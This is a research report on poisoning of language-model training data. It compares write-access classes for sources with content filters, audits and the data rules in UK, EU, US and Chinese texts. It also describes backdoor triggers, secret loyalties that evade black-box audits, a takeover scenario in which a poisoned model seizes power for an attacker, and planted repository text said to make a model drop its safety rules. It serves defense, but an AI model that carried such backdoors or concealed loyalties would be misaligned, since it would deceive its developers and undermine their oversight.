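Larkfield should not conclude that it is safe at 212 and in danger at 251. The threshold comes from one simple backdoor, planted with documents far longer than most comments. An expected number is also only an average, and if the attacker's comments all resemble one another, a single spam filter might block or admit nearly all of them.

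The calculation is more useful for comparing routes into the data. Comments account for over half of the known total, so Larkfield would gain far more by dealing with them than by improving its wiki snapshot. The class alone wouldn't have shown this, because comments and the wiki snapshot are both in class 1. The manuals have the highest inclusion probability, since Larkfield uses every one of them, but they are in a high class because very few people can change them.

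### Labels for documents and parts of pages

Under the low-water-mark rule, Larkfield's whole corpus would be in class 0 because of the vendor's file. Without that file, the corpus would be in class 1, as would almost any corpus that includes ordinary web pages.

Smaller units make the labels informative. Suppose 10,000 of Larkfield's 50,000 blog pages have open comment forms and the other 40,000 have no comments.

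| What gets its own label | Documents in classes 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 100,000 |
| Each source | 80,000 |
| Each document | 40,000 |
| Each part of a page | 30,000, plus the comments on another 10,000 |

If each source gets one label, every blog page is in class 1 because some blogs accept comments from strangers. If each document gets its own label, the 40,000 pages without comments move up to class 3. The remaining 10,000 pages each contain an article by the owner and comments by strangers. If these two parts get separate labels, the articles move up to class 3 too, and only the comments stay in class 1.

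Filters like those Graf and colleagues tested score whole pages, so labelling parts of a page would require changes at several stages. The extraction software would have to detect where the comments begin while it still has the page's code, and store that boundary with the plain text. Later stages would have to keep the boundary when they cut the text into pieces.

Some processing removes the boundary between the owner's text and readers' comments. If a blog's owner quotes a reader's comment in an article, the quotation puts a stranger's text in the owner's part of the page. If a language model rewrites the page in cleaner prose, it may combine a claim from the comments with a sentence from the article. The rewritten text should get the lower of the two classes. A developer who wants to keep the article in class 3 has to remove the comments before the page is rewritten.

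Labelling the data, however carefully, also doesn't raise the class of the finished model. Larkfield's chatbot learned from all of the documents, so under Biba's rule everything it writes is in class 0. A retrieval system can pass on the labels of the few passages it used for an answer, but an ordinary model has no record of which training data it drew on.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to teach a model some of this. The developer tags each part of the training data, and the model learns to report which part a behaviour came from. The method requires access to training, so outsiders cannot add it to a finished model. It is also unclear whether it would work with millions of small, overlapping sources. Write-access classes might avoid that problem, because Larkfield would need only seven tags. However, the tags in *DebugLM* mark where data came from, and a class that contains many unrelated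 subjects and styles may be harder to learn.

### What to do with each class

The table pairs each class with the controls that seem to suit it best. The pairing is a judgement, since no experiment has compared these controls across all the classes.

| Class | Controls |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exclude until the supplier explains where the data came from |
| 1 | Remove comments or filter them separately, delay capture where editors repair pages, reduce the weight of the rest |
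| 2 | Compare snapshots, reduce weight, keep out of late training |
| 3 | Compare snapshots and look for changes of ownership |
| 4 | Have a person review a sample, and allow in late training |
| 5 | Log every change and require a second person to approve it |
| 6 | Check the signature before each use |

**Exclusion** works best for data that a developer can do without. Larkfield could return the vendor's file and lose a fifth of its corpus. A developer of a large general model usually can't exclude the open web. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

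**Treating comments separately**, which Graf and colleagues call *comment-aware extraction*, would keep much more of the web. The developer either removes comments before extracting the text or applies stricter filters to them, for example on their quality or age. Removing them would cut Larkfield's expected number of poisoned documents from 212.5 to 92.5. It would also remove useful text, such as readers' corrections to articles, and might leave nothing of a forum, where users write almost all of the text.

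**Delayed capture** works only if somebody repairs the source during the delay. By Carlini and colleagues' estimate, a one-day delay would cut Larkfield's 6.5 poisoned wiki articles to about a fifth, or 1.3. A delay achieves nothing on a blog whose owner never deletes comments, or on a lapsed domain, where the new owner has no reason to remove the poison.

Graf and colleagues also propose that developers **compare snapshots** of a page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new text from users has appeared. But new comments are normal on any active page, so this would flag a lot of harmless text. It would also miss poison that was already in the first copy. The method may work better for class 3, where a complete change of subject on an old website could mean that someone else has bought the domain. Attackers could still avoid detection by leaving the old articles in place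 and adding a few of their own.

**Down-weighting** means that training draws on some documents less often. If Larkfield used only one in ten of its pages with comments, it would expect 12 poisoned pages from comments instead of 120. An attacker could cancel the reduction by posting ten times as many comments, and Larkfield would still lose the harmless text on the pages it left out. Weights can also help an attacker, because a developer who gives Wikipedia extra weight also gives extra weight to any poisoned article there.

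Graf and colleagues did not test any of their three proposals, so it is unknown how much poison each would remove. They add that attackers may find it easier to supply a large share of the text in languages that have less text online. The same class of source may therefore need stricter controls in Welsh than in English.

**Human review** is practical for small collections, such as fine-tuning data, but a reviewer who checks only whether each answer is right would miss an attack that uses correctly labeled examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that such attacks succeeded with as few as 100 examples. They changed how a model treated a phrase of the attacker's choosing across many tasks, and could become more effective as models grew.

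**Limits on late training** follow from the same result. Developers often take fine-tuning data from users, paid workers and the web, so some of it comes from low classes. There is far less of it than pretraining text, so a developer can be selective. Larkfield might pretrain on classes 1 to 6 but fine-tune only on classes 4 to 6. The 2023 paper also found that stopping the training early gives some protection, because the model's accuracy rises much faster than the effect of the poison, though the developer gives up some accuracy.

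**Limits on high-stakes answers** apply even if poisoned data has already reached the model. Larkfield could require its chatbot to base any answer about poisonous plants on a passage from class 4 or above, and to refuse to answer if it finds none.

Alber and colleagues built a more elaborate version for medicine, which checks what a model has already written:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into short statements, such as "aspirin may treat" followed by the name of a condition.
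2. A second program compares each statement with 416,302 medical relationships that software had extracted from PubMed.
3. If a statement has no match among them, the system flags it as possibly harmful.

The system caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. In effect, it checks a model trained on unreviewed sources against text from a reviewed one. It can also be wrong where PubMed is wrong, and TechSpot points out that the medical literature still contains treatments that doctors have since replaced. The low-water-mark rule, applied strictly, would put the system's verdicts in class 0, because GPT-4 extracts the statements and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

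## What do laws and standards ask about the origin of data?

The table lists the major official texts on the origin of training data. None of them requires a record of who could have changed a web page. If Larkfield followed them all, it would have a long file of web addresses, dates and licences, but no such record.

| | Joint guidance (US and allies) | UK code and ETSI standard | EU AI Act, Article 10 | EU template for public summaries | California, AB 2013 | China, GB/T 45654 |
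|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice | Voluntary | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | Binding since August 2025 for new models | Binding since January 2026 | Recommended |
| Name or address of source | Advised | Required for public data, with web address advised | Origin of the data | Main datasets and largest websites | Sources or owners | Required |
| Date obtained | Not specified | Advised | Not specified | Collection period for crawled data | Collection period | Timestamp for self-collected data |
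| How it was acquired | Advised | Required for public data | Required | Required | Whether bought or licensed | Required |
| Licence | No | Only in the UK guide | No | Whether commercial licences exist | Whether bought or licensed | Required |
| Sensitivity | Advised | No | Original purpose of personal data | No | Whether it includes personal information | Consent for personal information |
| Who could modify the source | No | No | No | No | No | No |

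### An address and a date

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has an unusually specific rule for publicly sourced training data. Developers "shall" document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it in the model. Under the next provision, the record "should" include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. In this code "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, though the whole code is voluntary. A developer could therefore arguably meet the requirement by labelling a billion documents "public web pages, 2025", without recording each page's address or collection time.

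The recommended details let developers check whether a reported attack reached their data. According to the code, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Suppose a developer learns that vandals changed Sam Altman's Wikipedia biography in August 2026. The developer can use the article's address and the time of capture to tell whether its copy includes the vandalism.

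This helps only after somebody has noticed an attack. A write-access class helps earlier, when someone is deciding whether to use a page and how much weight to give it. An address alone may not be enough to assign the class later, because a blog, for example, may have closed its comment form since then.

The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* shows how four kinds of organisation could follow the code. It extends the advice to retrieval, suggesting that a chatbot's developer log the address and time for all the data the chatbot retrieves. For commercial datasets, it suggests keeping the supplier's contact details and a link to the documentation. It also suggests that the operator of a large language model record "annotations for identified poisoning risks". The guide doesn't explain what these annotations should contain, but they could include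 a note that strangers can edit a page.

The code became the basis of a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology. The standard repeats the code's two provisions on public training data word for word. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, so the term does not cover poisoned retrieval documents, although the introduction mentions indirect prompt injection.

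Adopting the ETSI standard as a national standard doesn't make it law. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a company probably can't rely on following it as formal proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

It is also unclear how far the UK code covers companies that only sell data. Vendors who sell models and components without developing or deploying them are probably outside its scope. The code does cover "data custodians", who control data permissions and data integrity, and a data vendor might count as one. But the rule on documenting public data applies mainly to developers. A developer who buys a scraped dataset may therefore have to document scraping that the vendor did and never recorded.

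### What a vendor can truthfully certify

The May 2025 joint guidance from NSA (2025) goes further than the UK code on what happens to data after collection. NSA wrote it with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to trace where data came from, have each person who revises the data sign the change, and keep a signed, append-only record.

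The guidance also recommends certificates, in more than one strength:

- Providers of datasets and models certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data.
- Curators, who compile datasets, certify to the best of their ability that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it.

Since even a vendor that never looked can honestly sign the first, its value depends on how likely the vendor was to find any poison. Let p be the chance that a dataset contains poison before the buyer sees the certificate, and d the chance that the vendor would have discovered it. If the vendor is honest and raises no false alarms, the chance that a certified dataset contains poison is

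p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

As an invented example, suppose p is 10%. If the vendor never looked, d is 0 and the certificate leaves the risk at 10%. If the vendor would have found the poison 5% of the time, the risk falls only to about 9.5%. A 90% chance of finding it would cut the risk to 1.1%, but nobody has shown that a vendor can do this for a large text dataset. The UK code warns that developers usually discover poison late, or never, which suggests that d is small when a vendor signs.

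The weak certificate still has some use, because a vendor that knows of a poisoned website in its data can't sign without lying, and that could help a buyer in a later dispute. The certificate doesn't cover problems the vendor discovers after signing, unless the contract also requires the vendor to report them.

The curators' certificate would prove much more, but without the words "to the best of their ability" hardly any curator of a web-scale dataset could sign it truthfully, because such a dataset contains many false statements that nobody planted. With those words, what the certificate proves again depends on how hard the curator looked. Elsewhere in the guidance, NSA makes the better suggestion that curators and model providers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A buyer could use that evidence to estimate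 d.

### Which websites to trust

In the joint guidance, NSA also calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for crawled data and recommends looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer could accept a picture with its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them.

Consensus works only if different people write to those websites. An operation like the Pravda network could supply the whole consensus by itself, and a copied hoax such as Ben Black's would count twice. To count independent sources, a developer has to know something about who writes to each one. Consensus and write-access classes therefore work better together than alone. Requiring many copies would also remove much accurate text on obscure subjects, where there may be only one good page.

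The guidance also recommends adding clean training data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments suggesting that this does little against a simple backdoor, though it may still help against attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data.

The NSA advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Larkfield could perhaps follow this advice, but the developer of a large general model could hardly do so.

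### Sorting data by how the developer got it

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires their providers to have data management practices that cover how data is collected, where it comes from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The datasets also have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

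A dataset that anyone can edit could meet all of these requirements on the day an inspector reads it. Article 15 addresses the problem more directly by requiring measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The provider chooses the measures, which could include classifying sources by write access but don't have to.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025, which sorts data by how the developer acquired it:

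- publicly available datasets
- private datasets from third parties, either licensed by rights holders or obtained in other ways
- data crawled from websites
- data from users
- synthetic data
- data from other sources

These groups do not correspond to write-access classes. Larkfield's gardening blogs and seed-swapping forum would both count as crawled data, although the owner controls a blog article and any member can post on the forum. Its wiki snapshot would count as a publicly available dataset, but the same articles would count as crawled data if Larkfield had crawled them itself, even though the same people could have edited them.

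The template also leaves out many small websites. A developer lists the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. If it crawled a million domains, 900,000 could stay off the list. That is reasonable for a summary meant largely for copyright holders, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could place them all on unlisted sites. For commercially licensed data, the template requires little more than confirmation that licences exist and the type of content they cover. This helps explain why Adobe's summary could describe some sellers only as licensors that meet its requirements.

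Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, with a few exceptions such as systems for national defence. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, the collection period, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. Because the first item is "sources *or* owners", a developer could perhaps name the organisation that published a crawl and leave out the websites in it.

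xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California over the law in December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret objection is strongest against a detailed list of sources, and weaker against a public breakdown by write-access class, such as "30% from pages with open comment forms".

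### Sampling what a source contains

Under China's national standard GB/T 45654, the content of a sample determines whether a developer may use a source. The text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended standard, according to its catalogue entry. But it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, which gives their providers a practical reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

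The provider has to sample each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from the source. The provider then has to test the collected data the same way, and may not train on the source if the share is above 5%. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 types of risk, from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to discrimination, copyright infringement and false and harmful information.

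This can give the opposite result from a write-access classification. An open wiki passes if 1% of its content is objectionable, while a website with a single careful editor fails if 6% is. A source can be a whole domain, so a blog's articles and its readers' comments are normally judged together.

The 5% limit is also far too high to catch a small attack. If 250 of a source's million documents are poisoned, the poisoned share is 0.025%, which is 1/200 of the limit. Many poisoned documents wouldn't count towards the limit at all, because a page that praises one brand of glue, for example, is neither illegal nor obviously unhealthy.

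In the standard's suggested audit, people also read at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. A sample of 4,000 from that million would have about a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned document. But up to 160 items can fail, so the data would pass even if the reader recognised the poison. The limits are meant to keep objectionable content rare. For backdoors, the standard instead requires regular inspection of the trained model.

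The standard's rules on purchased data are stricter than those in the other texts. The provider needs a valid contract, and the seller has to give commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. If the seller can't, the provider may not use the data. The provider also has to review what it receives, and the suggested audit covers at least 10% of the purchase records. Larkfield would have to reject its vendor's file, which came with no list of sources. However, the standard doesn't specify how detailed the seller's account of the source has to be, so "public web pages" might be enough.

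If a dataset consists of web addresses and a provider downloads the content behind them, the State Administration for Market Regulation standard treats that content as data the provider collected itself. The provider then needs its own collection records, and the suggested audit checks at least 1,000 items for details such as a timestamp and source. For a dataset like LAION-400M, those records would show when the provider downloaded each image but not whether the image had changed since the maintainer listed it, because the standard doesn't require a hash check.

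### Where the texts come closest to recording writers

Several of the texts call for records of who wrote or changed something, but only where an organisation already controls access. The signatures that NSA recommends identify whoever revised a dataset. NSA also recommends content credentials, which let creators attach signed information about themselves and their edits to a picture or other media. The UK government guide suggests logging a user ID for every change to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It does not suggest identifying the people who can edit a web page in the training data.

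China's standard comes close to controlling write access for annotators, the people who label training data. They must pass an assessment before they start work, and nobody may both label and review data in the same task. The second rule is the separation of duties that Clark and Wilson described in 1987. These rules limit who can write the labels, but don't apply to the people who wrote the text being labelled.

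A draft companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), comes closest to requiring a record of who can write to a source. It requires providers to attach a user's identification number to each sample the user supplies, so an investigator could find everything one account contributed. But the number identifies the person who supplied a sample, not everyone who could have supplied or altered it, and storing it creates a privacy risk. For web pages, the draft requires only an address.

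The draft also requires providers to record which version of a model generated each synthetic sample used for fine-tuning, and when. A buyer could use this record to check whether the generator shares a base model with the buyer's own model. Providers must also sort training data into categories and grades, but the draft doesn't set the criteria, so a provider could presumably include write access among them.

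The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), is also a recommended standard and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its table of contents still has sections on collecting, preparing and using data. CSET had found no public copy of the full text by November 2025, so it is uncertain whether the final version kept the user's identification number from the draft or added anything about who can modify a source.

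## Does knowing who can write to a source keep poisoned data out?

Nobody seems to have shown that sorting a language model's training data by who could write to it keeps poisoned data out. The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, working with much simpler models, grouped training data by origin and removed every group that made the model worse.

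### Removing one group at a time

Their main example was a network of sensors, some of which an attacker controls. One false reading hardly changes a model, but all the readings from one sensor together may change it a lot. If the defender has some trusted data, the method works like this:

1. Choose a feature of the data's origin, such as the device or the user account, and group the untrusted data by it.
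2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the first group.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the group does better, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group.

The researchers tested this on support vector machines, which classify data points by drawing a boundary between the classes. The devices were made up, and each supplied either only genuine points or only poisoned ones. The table shows the accuracy with 50 points per device, where guessing would score 50%.

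| Devices the attacker controls | All poison removed | No defence | Older method, which judges single points | Removal by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

At 30%, removal by device recovered about half of the lost accuracy. At 10%, it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it discarded some devices the attacker didn't control. Baracaldo and colleagues write that neither method helps once the attacker controls half the devices. This held with 100 data points per device, but removal by device still helped with 10, 50 or 70.

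The method needs a lot of trusted data. With 1,000 training points, it needed at least 120 trusted points to help at all and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the results levelled off at 150 trusted points, which is more than the 120 points in the training set.

A second version works without trusted data. It uses half of each group for training and half for testing, and leaves a group out of both halves when judging it. Otherwise, an attacker's data would influence whether it is kept. In a simulation with 200 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison only from the training half improved the model but lowered its measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison in the test half now counted as errors. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. This small simulation is the only evidence for the second version.

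### From sensors to language models

The method assumes that poisoned data is concentrated in particular sources. If an attacker leaves one comment on each of 6,000 blogs and the data is grouped by website, removing any one blog changes almost nothing. Grouping by write-access class would put all those comments together, so it might work better here, but discarding the group would also discard every legitimate comment.

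Backdoors are a more basic problem for Baracaldo and colleagues' test, which was designed for attacks that make a model less accurate and so looks for a loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so the test would probably have kept their poisoned data. It would work if the trusted data included the trigger, but a developer who knew the trigger could search for it directly.

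The method also needs a new training run for each group. Larkfield could afford that for its six sources, but nobody could afford it for a million websites.

As of 2026, there seems to be no published test of the method on a language model. The nearest is *DebugLM*, which trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five tagged datasets. The models named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions. A small separate classifier scored 98% to 99%, which suggests that the datasets were easy to tell apart. When answers were restricted to a single letter, the tagged models did much better than the separate methods. A developer can also make such a model refuse nearly all questions that resemble a chosen dataset. This hides a subject without removing any poison, and a backdoor's trigger need not resemble the dataset it came from.

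For retrieval, *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that ranks its inputs by how far it trusts their source. In a test, it resisted 94% of planted instructions, up from 27%, and 87% when attackers adapted to it. The improvement came from how the system wraps untrusted text, so the test does not measure how much the ranking itself helps. The system also learned to attribute a fact to its less trusted source, doing so 92% of the time, up from 0%. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

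*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank as the sign of reliability. It has a model answer the question from each retrieved document separately, then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. With a perfect contradiction detector, this would remove every poisoned document whenever fewer than half the documents are poisoned. It wouldn't have filtered out Germain's page about hot-dog-eating journalists, because the page ranked well and nothing contradicted it.

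### When a few people control an open source

The classes rank a source higher if fewer people can write to it, but a small group can also corrupt it. From at least 2011 to 2020, a few administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. They reverted edits by people who disagreed, and banned and blocked those editors. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, called it a "collection and labor camp".

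In principle, the same people could edit this Wikipedia as any other. But other editors could not repair the articles, because the people distorting them could block repairs. Delaying a snapshot by a day would therefore not have helped.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why the Serbian Wikipedia escaped capture when the Croatian one, which was similar in age and faced similar threats, did not. One of the Serbian edition's founders told them that anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and after two months could also appoint administrators. On the Croatian edition, one person was for a time practically the only active member who could appoint them. The Serbian edition was therefore safer while giving more people control.

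The number of editors alone doesn't explain the difference. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions each had only about 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 on the Croatian one, but nobody took them over. Kharazian and colleagues think the two smaller editions were less attractive targets because they had fewer readers or less connection to a national identity. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, since it comes from 15 interviews. It still suggests that a classifier should record who can overrule other writers, as well as who can write.

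### Stolen accounts, insiders and logs

Small groups do have an advantage against stolen passwords. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, this probability is about 6% for three people and 64% for fifty. Both groups would be in class 5, "named staff", so the record should include the number of people as well as the class.

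Even when few people can write to a source, one stolen account or dishonest employee may be enough to poison it. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. That reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, but an insider can study the company's filters and write data that gets past them, so each attacker has a better chance of success.

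The usual reply is that an organisation can log everything a small, known group does and hold each member responsible, which it can't do with strangers who submit a comment form. Schneier makes the general point in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* that understanding why a system failed requires reliable logs. Logs are especially useful after somebody finds one bad file, because the organisation can then check everything else the same account added.

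This works only if the people in the log can't rewrite it. On the Croatian Wikipedia, two members of the ruling group were "checkusers", volunteers who can see technical data about accounts to catch abuse. According to one interviewee, one of them fabricated such data to try to prove his innocence. The threat of punishment also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service using somebody else's account.

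### Attackers who can write to the pipeline

The case for tamper-proof records of all training data comes mainly from people who worry about *secret loyalties*. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to work normally. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in the IAPS report *AI Integrity* that a state or an insider could plant one by poisoning training data.

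*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could end in catastrophe. A model secretly loyal to an attacker takes over most of a company's AI research and passes its loyalty on to later models, which eventually seize power for the attacker. Forethought thinks this becomes possible only when AI systems are as good at AI research as human experts. Banerjee and Aarne likewise think that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker.

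If data can enter a training run without a record, an auditor could check every recorded document and still miss poisoned data. With a complete record, a company can filter the data before training and use the saved copy to guide its tests afterwards. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the trained model and watching for misbehaviour. The trigger of an ordinary backdoor has to appear in the training data, so this test could reveal the backdoor and its trigger. It would be expensive, and the company might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

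It could also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although nothing in the data had taught it to.

Forethought suspects that the leading companies rely on tests of the trained model and don't reliably prevent someone from swapping that model for another. It wants them to prevent swaps and keep tamper-proof records, and it thinks they will probably have such records by the time these attacks could be catastrophic. Because they might not, it would put about 55% of new research effort into defences that work without the records and 40% into defences that use them. These are the author's judgements, not experimental results.

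Classifying outside sources does little against an attacker who can write to the company's own pipeline. Suppose a Larkfield employee adds 250 poisoned files to the folder of manuals. The manuals are in class 5, so the files would avoid the stricter filters for comments and could enter the fine-tuning data. Someone who can edit the labels could also move poisoned data from any other source into class 5.

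A careful classification counts the people who can change the company's own copies. But the same staff can change every document, so counting them gives an investigator no reason to suspect one document more than another. Requiring a second person to approve each change would help more.

Tamper-proof records also have gaps. An insider who submits poisoned data through the normal process leaves a valid record. The company also has to show that the model was trained on the recorded data. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking individual training steps for signs of a backdoor. Records of the data don't help if an attacker replaces the finished model. For that, Banerjee proposes a signed record of how the model was trained, with regular checks of the running model against a reference hash.

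Classification might have helped against one attack that IAPS cites as real, because it came from outside. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, whose hosts are in class 2, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it to drop its safety rules. But the evidence is weak. The report cites an account that Pliny co-wrote, and Banerjee wrote in an earlier blog post that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories.

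### What it costs to leave out open sources

A developer could keep out most strangers' data by using only sources that few people can write to. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls collecting only from trusted sources a promising approach, but warns that good training data is scarce and that trusted sources may turn out to be unreliable.

The closest measurement of how restricting training data affects performance comes from restricting it by licence. The Common Pile, a collection released in 2025, contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Those Llama models were already old, so this doesn't show how much performance a leading developer would lose under the same restriction today.

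An open licence is also a poor guide to who can write to a source. Wikipedia and much public code have open licences, and the Common Pile includes both, while a newspaper archive that only a few editors can change usually doesn't have one. A model trained only on sources in classes 4 to 6 would have far less text, and nobody seems to have measured how much worse it would be.

Smaller languages would probably lose the most from a rule against open editing. The four Wikipedias in the closely related languages of Croatia, Serbia, Bosnia and Montenegro had about 1.42 million articles when Kharazian and colleagues counted them. The rule would remove all four editions, including the three that nobody had captured. Leaving out just the Croatian edition would remove only 15% of the articles, but those are the ones written for Croatian readers.

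Restricting sources also changes whose views a model learns. If Larkfield dropped its forum from its chatbot's sources and kept its manuals, the chatbot would lose gardeners' complaints about seeds that don't grow but keep the company's description of those seeds.

### Filters and tests of the finished model

Content filters examine the text itself, so they can catch crude poison even in a trusted source. They are much worse at catching poison that looks like ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model used as a judge, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most of the filters found none of the poison. The best one missed most of it and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means a filter finds all the poison and raises no false alarms.

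Even knowing how an attack works may not be enough to filter out the poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested eleven defences that work on the data, some with a full description of the attack, and none reliably stopped it. The paper recommends combining provenance with audits of both the dataset and the finished model.

Testing the finished model can in principle catch poison from any source, but testers must find the situation that triggers the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. They tried five kinds of test that only prompted the model, and found nothing until the testers knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best detection rate was 17%. Forethought had guessed that such tests could probably catch a secret loyalty today,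 though it may have had a broader loyalty in mind.

Lamerton and Roger also had a language model read samples of the training conversations and rate how suspicious they were. The model identified poisoned examples, but less precisely as they became rarer. The lowest share of poisoned examples they tested was about 3%, roughly 20,000 times the share of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus.

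Access to the training data can also make tests of a model more effective. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors who had the model's parameters and training data found the goal, while those who could only query the model did not.

The table compares the three controls. The entries are judgements, since no experiment has tried all three against the same attacks.

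| Attack | Write-access classes | Content filter | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger, in blog comments | Mark the comments as risky | Often catches it | Miss it without the trigger |
| Plausible false claims about an obscure subject | Mark an open source as risky | Usually misses them | Catch them if someone asks about the subject |
| A captured wiki | Rank it no lower than other wikis | Usually misses it | Catch it if testers know the subject |
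| Synthetic data from a biased model | Mark it as risky if the vendor doesn't name the model | Often misses it | May catch the bias |
| An insider who adds files | Miss it | May miss it, because the insider can study the filter | May catch the result |
| A swapped model | Miss it | Misses it | May catch it if testers use the running copy |

Classes are probably most useful for deciding which documents to examine closely when a developer can't examine them all. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the developer can have a person or a strong model examine only 100. If the developer picks them at random from the whole corpus, the chance of including at least one poisoned document is about 2.5%. If all the poisoned documents are among the 50,000 pages with open comment forms and the developer picks only from those pages, the chance rises to 39%. But if an insider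 put the poisoned documents among the manuals, checking only pages with comment forms would find none of them, so the developer should also check some documents from the highest classes.
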